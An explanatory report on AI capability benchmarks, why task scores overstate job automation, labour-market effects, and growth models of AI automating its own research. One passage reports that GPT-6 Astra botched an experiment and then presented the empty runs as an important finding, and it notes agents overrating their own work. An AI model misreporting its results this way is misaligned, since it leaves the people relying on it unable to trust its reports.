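OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more office work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a hospital supplier's client or compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

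For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human work and chose the better one or called it a tie. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because the models' work has recognisable features and Grok's occasionally included its own name. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so many of the choices depended partly on taste.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original tests, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good experts who tied 14% of the time would each win 43% of comparisons, and so match or beat the other in 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, so graders usually preferred its work to a professional's.

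Yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4%. Most GDPval tasks are to produce documents or spreadsheets, which suit language models much better than animation or floor plans. The tasks are also shorter, and the instructions contain everything the model needs to know. In a real office, finding out what the client wants and which spreadsheet is current can be a large part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its performance fell.

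APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, is meant to reproduce some of this mess. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%, even though the tasks take experts only about two hours each. But Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so they may not represent those professions fairly.

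### The psychometric battery

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with an educated adult in a ten-part test. For each area, they describe what a person should be able to do and give examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can then test a model by hand. GPT-4 scored 27 points out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
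| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, reasoning, sight and hearing. Memory hardly changed, and GPT-5 lost points on retrieval partly because models make things up when they can't recall a fact.

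The total depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. Adding them lets a perfect score in mathematics offset a zero for lasting memory. A reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that a formula that penalises uneven profiles lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

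GPT-5's scores of 57% on this battery and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index are hard to compare, but they show that a respectable total is a poor guide to how much work a model can finish. Its scores on individual abilities are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failed projects to weaknesses in particular abilities, especially in architecture and game design, where an agent has to look at what it has made and notice that it's wrong.

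### Why task success is not job automation

Suppose a job consists of 20 linked tasks, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An AI system does each task correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it completes the whole job without a mistake is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To get through the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to do each task correctly about 99.7% of the time.

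The share of jobs completed without a mistake depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. It could be as high as 95% if the mistakes all fell in the same few jobs, or zero if every job contained one.

Something similar happens when graders mark one piece of work against many criteria. On a test of legal work, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 16.91% of tasks. A reader of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) posted these figures on the discussion site Hacker News. Some of the missed criteria may have been trivial, but a lawyer would still need to read the whole document to find out.

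Human workers also make mistakes, but they check their work and correct it. Suppose the AI system gets a second attempt at each task where a checker finds a mistake, with the same 95% chance of success, and the checker never rejects good work. The share of jobs completed without a mistake then depends on how many mistakes the checker finds.

| Mistakes the checker finds | Jobs completed without a mistake |
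|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
| All | 95% |

So a good checker solves most of the problem. Checking works best in programming, where a computer can often run a test and report an error at once. The Center for AI Safety found that a critic agent also improved results on freelance projects, because the other agents overrated their own work. But the Center's AI judge accepted far too much bad work, which suggests that an AI critic would also miss many mistakes. A second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first, for example if the model has misunderstood the brief.

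People can do the checking instead. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who asks an AI to do a task, reviews the result, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the task personally if the AI keeps failing. They found that this could save time and money. For example, suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking the AI's version takes one hour, and three-quarters of the versions are good enough. If the expert does the remaining quarter without asking the AI again, the average time per task is 2.75 hours. That would more than double the expert's productivity, but an expert would still be involved in every task.

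Hong and colleagues tested this gap at their employer, Epoch AI, using tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a checker who read only its report could easily have believed it.

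Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The test was small and took place at one unusual organisation, whose staff set the standard. Still, it is closer to an employer's decision than a comparison of two finished documents is, because the models had to find the context and use the tools that employees use.

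### Work that the tests leave out

Few of these tasks last longer than a couple of weeks. The longest project in the Remote Labor Index took a person 450 hours. A project manager, by contrast, may spend two years on a building, during which the budget can shrink, the architect can leave, and decisions made in the first month can cause problems in the twentieth. None of these tests measures how well an AI could use written notes in place of lasting memory over two years.

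The tests also measure almost nothing about working with other people. In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets one set of instructions per task and makes one submission. Real clients change their minds, and much of a consultant's skill is discovering that the client has asked for the wrong thing. An AI might be good at this, since it's patient and always available, but a test can't show that if the AI isn't able to ask questions.

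Employers also want someone to be accountable. An engineer who signs off a bridge can lose their licence if it falls down, and the client is paying partly for that signature. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that most business leaders didn't trust AI to automate tasks without a human involved. Managers trusted work from people, whether or not they used AI, more than work from AI alone, and the gap was growing. Better models may have increased trust in AI since then. But if employers want a human involved because of legal liability, better work won't be enough, and somebody will have to change the rules or insure the AI.

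Few of the freelance projects resemble AI research, so the recent gains on them are some evidence against a complete split between the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms and broader economic ones. Cunningham and colleagues assume such a split for simplicity. The gains don't show that the two kinds of ability will keep improving together.

### Effects on productivity and employment

An Upwork study that Axios reported in mid-2025 found that AI was replacing some freelance work, but only in narrow areas. Demand for repetitive coding had dipped, yet freelancers who used coding skills for at least a quarter of their work were earning 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This fits tests from that time, in which the best agents could complete fewer than 3% of freelance projects.

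More recent evidence from the same marketplace shows that work is changing, not only disappearing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from this conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects could hide a decline elsewhere. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and early 2026. Freelancers seem to have become more interchangeable, because a less experienced worker with AI can now produce work closer to an expert's. Experts could therefore lose much of their pay advantage even if no jobs disappear.

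AI is also changing who does which tasks. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A salesperson, for instance, might explore customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. Companies may then need fewer analysts long before AI can do an analyst's whole job, or more analysts if cheaper analysis leads companies to want much more of it.

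These figures cover freelancers and ChatGPT users, and none of them measures output per worker or total employment across companies. Freelance work may also change sooner than ordinary employment, because a client can choose not to post the next project, while an employer has to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave.

Hong and colleagues suggest that economic effects have lagged behind test scores partly because work that meets 65% of an employer's standards still needs a person to find and fix what falls short, so the employer can't hand the task over. Once AI meets the full standard, the employer can hand the task over quickly. This has happened at Epoch with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first attempt. Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it.

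## The growth model of AI systems doing AI research

The model assumes that a company can fully automate its AI research at no greater cost than its human staff. Current systems fall short of that, but the assumption reduces the feedback loop to one short equation. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers, one for how much extra researchers help and one for how quickly improvements get harder to find.

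### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues get their figure of 20 million automated researchers by dividing 10¹³ tokens a day by 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day. The second number is less certain because it measures how much models wrote in research tests, which may be a poor guide to how much they got done. Their range of 2 million to 200 million allows for that number being about ten times too high or too low.

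The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a day of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older approach divides the company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, and gives only about 100,000. Even that is about ten times the total staff of the frontier companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, including non-researchers.

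Expert-level AI might at first need far more compute than the token-based figures assume, since recent models do better when they spend more compute on each problem. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of a few thousand people.

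Such a system would be too expensive to count as full automation. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, when the engineer would cost $50 to $100. An AI that cost as much as the engineer would be 5 to 100 times more expensive to run than GPT-5, so the number of researchers would fall from 20 million to between 200,000 and 4 million. But according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a company with a fixed stock of chips, but even a much slower fall would multiply the workforce within a few years.

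### From researchers to progress

Economists already had an equation that connects the number of researchers to the speed of technological progress. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, developed it because earlier models predicted that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster, and data from industrialised countries contradicted them. Applied to AI, the equation is

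speed of improvement = E^λ × A^(1−β)

where ^ marks a power. A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency, and E is research effort, which here means the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) describes the fishing-out effect, in which ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of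 A takes twice as long as the one before.

With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even a steady percentage growth rate, because the denominator keeps rising. Technology in the wider economy keeps growing because the number of researchers grows. This is why the long-run growth rate in Jones's model depends on population growth.

Now suppose the number of researchers doubles. The top of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^λ, and progress speeds up. As A improves, the bottom rises as well, and by the time A has doubled λ/β times the growth rate is back where it started. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

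r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times A, the measure of how good the software is, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, at least when effort grows at a steady rate. If r is 2, for example, doubling all the research ever done on a problem makes the software four times as good.

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties it to A instead. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

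growth rate of A = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially. Since λ is larger than β exactly when r is above 1, r alone determines whether progress accelerates. In the earlier toy case, where each doubling took three times as much work as the last, r is about 0.63. Where each doubling took one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7.

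The constant k, which represents the size of the workforce, doesn't appear in the condition. A company would progress much faster with 200 million researchers than with 2 million, but the number wouldn't affect whether its progress accelerated.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from historical data on three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. The example starts from roughly today's pace, with software improvements doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6.

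The growth rate is ten times higher after about eight and a half doublings. Rounding up to nine, the time this takes is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then A has risen 512-fold, and what would now be a year of progress takes about five weeks. Later doublings add very little time. If the series went on for ever, it would sum to

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

and A would become infinite less than two months after the tenfold point.

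This acceleration has to stop eventually. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 when AI runs into computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. If acceleration stopped after only five doublings, A would have risen 32-fold in 14 months, and progress would have peaked at about four times today's pace. That would still be dramatic, but a company's managers and a government might barely keep up.

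With λ = 0.7 and β = 1 in the same equation, r is 0.7, and progress keeps slowing but never stops. Each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the second takes 5.5 months and the third takes 6.8. After 17 months A has risen 8-fold instead of 512-fold, and nine doublings take about nine years.

Ord notes that economists who use Jones's equation take λ to be at most 1, because doubling the number of researchers shouldn't more than double the speed of progress. The first example's value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is possible, because large teams can sometimes specialise in ways that small ones can't. But a more likely explanation is that compute was growing rapidly over the same years, so the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution by including progress that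 came partly from better-equipped data centres.

Reducing λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would lower r to about 0.99, and the acceleration would disappear. This probably understates r, because refitting the historical data with λ fixed at 1 would also change β. If r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and progress would still accelerate, though less sharply.

| Case | λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | A becomes infinite |
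|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' example | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months | After 19 months |
| Same r, with λ at 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% as long | 21 months | After 26 months |
| Same β, with λ at 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% as long | 42 months | Never |
| Contrasting case | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 123% as long | 107 months | Never |

The table also shows that r doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β.

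The starting pace also matters. Chan and colleagues begin at today's pace, with no jump when AI takes over, although the research workforce would presumably have grown enormously by then. Forethought guesses that the doubling time might drop to a month or two at that point. If the first doubling in the example above took one month, the tenfold speed-up would arrive in under four months.

Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1, if it starts quickly enough. In one of Forethought's scenarios, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this gain may be similar to what the best AI systems currently gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The systems improving in this scenario could also already do all of AI research.

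### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

Jones's equation makes the speed of improvement depend on a power of A. In equations of this kind, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord finds equations of other forms, no less reasonable, in which growth is faster than exponential but has no such singularity.

His main example is a speed of improvement proportional to A × log A. Suppose A is the number of automated researchers, and each one's contribution rises slowly, with the logarithm of A, because a larger population provides more colleagues to learn from. The result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion in the fifth year. This growth is extremely fast, but the quantity remains finite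 in every year.

| Speed of improvement in proportion to | How A grows over time (t) | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | Slower than exponential |
| A | e^t | Exponential |
| A × log A | e^(e^t) | Hyper-exponential, never infinite |
| A × (log A)² | Infinite at a finite date | Singular |
| A² | Infinite at a finite date | Singular |

Growth is singular if A reaches infinity in a finite time. That time is the sum of the times that all the small gains in A take. Each gain takes less time as the speed of improvement rises, and the sum is finite if the speed rises quickly enough. A speed of A × log A rises slightly too slowly, so the sum is infinite and growth is not singular.

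The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and a little duplicated effort could push A × log A back below exponential growth, but growth within that gap could still mislead someone watching an AI company. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is hyper-exponential, and someone who had only seen equations with powers of A might conclude that a singularity was coming. But there would never be one if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points.

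Ord concludes more broadly from this that nobody can establish from a limited stretch of data whether growth is singular. That depends on how the speed of improvement behaves at every level of A, including levels far beyond those observed. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence that progress will accelerate at first, but poor evidence about how far the acceleration will go.

### The time each round takes

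The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency instantly sped up further research. In practice, AI research happens in rounds. Researchers find an improvement, train a model that uses it, check the model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with the time between generations in a growing population.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, singular growth is impossible, however large the gains from each round. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A. Growth can be singular only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

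Ord illustrates this condition with a case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. If AI took over the research behind these gains, each doubling would double the speed of the researchers, and they would need half as long for the next one. The first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

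If each round must take at least one month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which brings computers to 32 times their original speed after 46.5 months. Each later doubling takes one month, so computers become about 4,000 times faster every year, but there is no singularity. If each one-month round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would still be hyper-exponential.

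The total time can also grow without limit even though each round is shorter than the last, as happens if the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec found where the boundary between finite and unlimited total time lies in Solomonoff's scenario. The total is finite if the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, but not if they are only 10 and 100 times as fast.

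For AI software, the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds is the training run, which can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. For their timetable to hold, companies would have to make several doublings of progress between training runs, improve models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much shorter.

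Forethought thinks developers could plausibly work around long training times. Improving a finished model with further training, better instructions and better software around it is quicker than training a new one. Developers can also use gains in training efficiency to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its next run to a third of the length and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. The length of a run is also partly a commercial choice, since companies won't want to spend three months training a model that is likely to be out of date in weeks. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

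Ord is more doubtful about how far rounds can shrink. The loops that might contribute to better AI take from seconds, for an agent rewriting the software around itself, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks each of the others could become much shorter before reaching a minimum.

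In the trajectory he finds plausible, automation first shortens the rounds, and the growth rate climbs. The rounds then approach their minimum length, and growth settles into an exponential much steeper than human researchers could manage. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off. Only the first phase is hyper-exponential, but the second could be just as hard for a government to cope with. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

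This makes generation time worth measuring in its own right. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report it, especially for large training runs. A company presumably knows how long its last few rounds took, whereas r has to be estimated statistically, with wide margins of error.

### More researchers or better ones

In the simplest version of the growth model, every automated researcher is as capable as the first, and progress only makes them cheaper to run. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". A company that started with 20 million automated researchers would have around 10 billion of the same ability by the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month period.

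AI companies don't usually use their gains this way. Forethought contrasts GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, with GPT-4, which was much more capable and excited developers far more. Gains in training efficiency in particular tend to lead to better models, because a company that can train the same model with half the compute will often train a larger one.

Chan and colleagues account for better models in the equation by assuming that a gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers. If training becomes twice as efficient, each new model does the work of two old ones, and E remains proportional to A. They acknowledge that this assumption is questionable, because one brilliant researcher may find something that no number of mediocre ones would. In that case, doubling capability helps more than doubling the headcount, and the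 equation underestimates progress. Ord agrees that the efficiency version is something like a lower bound, since AI systems could work on their own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

But that argument only works if companies know how to turn compute and ideas into better AI researchers. Models learn mathematics and programming from quick checks on their work, and there are no such checks for choosing a research direction. Ord suspects that performance in such areas could level off even with unlimited compute. A company might then have billions of AI researchers that are excellent at experiments but only adequate at choosing which to run.

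Some economists model the two kinds of progress separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one quantity for how much an AI system produces from a unit of compute and another for the share of research tasks it can do at all. That share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the paper models partial automation.

The choice of measure can affect whether progress seems to be accelerating. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously the right way to measure A.

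Singular growth is less sensitive to this, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But a measure of a system's ability can become infinite while the system remains limited in other ways. Suppose A is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If A became infinite, the system would have stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord points out that a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given probability, is a similar measure. It could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or was slow to learn anything new. The same is true of efficiency, since a system that cost nothing to run might still be bad at some kinds of thinking.

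### Dividing research among millions of workers

The equation gives strange results for very large changes in the workforce. Suppose a company replaces 2,000 human researchers with 20 million automated ones. That is 10,000 times as many, so with λ = 0.7 research becomes about 630 times faster, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes about five hours. With λ = 1.40 it takes about 30 seconds. Chan and colleagues' example avoids this by starting at today's pace, but the equation sets no limit on how fast research can go with a large enough workforce. They note that researchers have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than these speeds.

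*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is a basic flaw. A second bakery with the same staff and ovens can produce as much bread as the first, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can work on different useful pieces at the same time and then combine the results. A λ below 1 allows for some duplication, but still implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in an afternoon.

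Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify a possible improvement, install it and test it, and probably do this several times before the factory makes robots any faster. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

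He calls tools of this kind "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools allow people or machines to use at once. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual result holds. If they improve a little more slowly, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If they improve only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation could raise the growth rate, but the rate would not keep rising.

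In their example, Chan and colleagues assume that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once doubles whenever A doubles. If that number rose by only 74% instead, and the limit applied from the start, each doubling would take about 93% as long as the last, rather than 76%, and A would become infinite in about five years rather than 19 months. If the number rose by less than about 65%, progress would slow down. The values of λ and β are the same in all three cases.

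The limit in AI research has two main causes. First, experiments contain steps that have to happen in order, since each stage of a training run starts from the results of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't make every experiment shorter. Second, the researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can come up with a million different things worth trying and learn from each other's results.

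A new copy of an automated researcher starts with everything the others knew when they were trained, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-off jump in how many can work together. Automated researchers also won't leave to found competitors, which he thinks could help progress a great deal. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied.

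Trammell still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects to the usual evidence for one, and especially to forecasts of its timing, because past growth rates don't show how many researchers can usefully work at once when there are suddenly millions of them. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed amount of time to work on it. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools change that number.

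## Models of partial automation and bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except ten days of it. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes ten. As long as every step is necessary, the project can never go more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show that adding processors can speed up some programs only slightly.

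A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. But once AI does its 90% of the work ten times faster, further speed helps very little. Making it a hundred times faster only cuts the project from 19 days to about 11. After that, the project can get much faster only if the ten days of human work shrink. Whether partly automated research could keep accelerating therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human work.

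### A model with two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, builds this into a growth model. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks. A fixed human staff can do all of them, and AI running on a fixed stock of inference compute can do some. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both rise with A, the level of AI technology.

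Progress follows the same equation as under full automation, with a growth rate of E^λ ÷ A^β, but research effort E now combines the work of people and machines. Tadepalli shows that progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη > β (the efficiency condition)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (the capability condition)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ (lambda) | How much extra research effort speeds up progress |
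| β (beta) | How quickly improvements get harder to find |
| η (eta) | Percentage rise in efficiency when A rises by 1% |
| μ (mu) | Percentage fall in the share of tasks only humans can do when A rises by 1% |
| σ (sigma) | How easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of others, between 0 (not at all) and 1 |

Each condition comes from a ceiling on total research effort, which can't exceed the human staff plus the labour the chips supply. Since the number of people and chips is fixed, this total can grow only through efficiency, which is proportional to A^η. Substituting this into the growth equation limits the long-run growth rate to a constant times A^(λη−β), which increases with A only if λη > β. When η = 1, this condition is the same as r > 1 under full automation.

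To find the other ceiling, imagine that AI does every task it can do instantly and for free. All the human staff would move to the tasks that remain. If L is the size of the staff and h is the share of tasks only humans can do, research effort could then reach at most

L ÷ h^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0 and a tenth of the tasks left to humans, the ceiling is ten times the human staff, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5, it is a hundred times, because abundant automated work partly makes up for the scarce human work. The ceiling rises as h shrinks, but it has to rise faster than improvements become harder to find.

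To illustrate how fast that is with made-up numbers, let λ be 1, β 0.8, η 1 and σ 0.5, so that the efficiency condition holds. If μ is 0.5, each doubling of A removes 29% of the remaining tasks that only humans can do, and in the long run raises the growth rate by about 15%. If μ is 0.3, each doubling removes only 19% of them, and the growth rate eventually falls by about 13% per doubling. Progress then slows even though AI keeps taking over more of the research and becoming more efficient.

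Making some tasks more efficient does not remove the limits set by the others, a problem economists know as the Baumol effect. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in the eighteenth century, while manufacturing needs far less labour, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Similarly, if AI keeps getting more efficient at writing code but never learns to interpret confusing results, the pace of research will eventually depend on how quickly people can interpret them.

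Greater AI capability alone can't sustain the growth rate. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 3,000 more. Once AI can do 75% of the tasks, the company can divide its 4,000 workers evenly across all the tasks. If AI then learns the remaining 25%, the company can spread the same chips over more tasks, but it still has 4,000 workers. To get more workers out of those chips, it needs more efficient AI. Without that, the workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate falls.

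In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero, but progress can accelerate the whole time as that share falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, so an explosion doesn't require full automation. This result depends on μ staying constant, which means that each doubling of A has to remove the same proportion of the remaining human work, even when only the tasks that are hardest to automate are left. If the last few per cent consist mostly of choosing what to research, and AI learns to do this much more slowly than it learned to code, μ will fall and the acceleration may stop.

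Tadepalli separated capability from efficiency because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the new model, no number of students can do a task that is beyond them. Within a single task, though, enough less efficient workers can still match a more efficient one. An AI with better judgement than any human about research directions would count only as more efficient, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also omits the compute that experiments use.

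### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues use a more flexible method that doesn't require a particular equation for research. They draw AI progress as a network of arrows, each running from an input to something it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%.

In the central loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 1.2%. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities, 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. A second loop runs directly from algorithms to discovery, because what researchers already know affects how hard the next discovery is. In Jones's equation, the strength of this loop is 1 − β. If that is 0.2, their combined strength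 is 0.8.

A total of 0.8 means that when algorithms get 1% better, researchers make absolute gains only 0.8% faster. They would have to make them 1% faster to keep the same percentage growth rate, so growth slows. If better AI later raised the 1.2 to 2, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate without extra people or chips. Progress always accelerates when the total is above one. In the special case of full automation, the central loop has a strength of λ and the total is 1 − β + λ, so progress accelerates exactly when λ is larger than β.

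Multiplying the elasticities avoids the need to agree on a unit of capability. If a different scale doubled the first elasticity, it would halve the second, and the product would stay the same.

The elasticities also change over time. The effect of AI capability on discovery grows as AI learns to do more of the research, and shrinks if another input runs short. A total above one this year may therefore not stay above one next year.

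*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and extends it to several organisations. If they share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. Suppose each gain at one company leads to further gains in the next development cycle, worth 0.7 of the original at the same company and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company could keep the process going alone, but together they produce further gains worth 1.1 times the original. A regulator who examined the two companies separately would conclude that both were below the threshold of 1.

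### Acceleration that stays narrow

Cunningham and colleagues draw a network in which the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms feed back into the central loop, while the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy do not feed into anything else.

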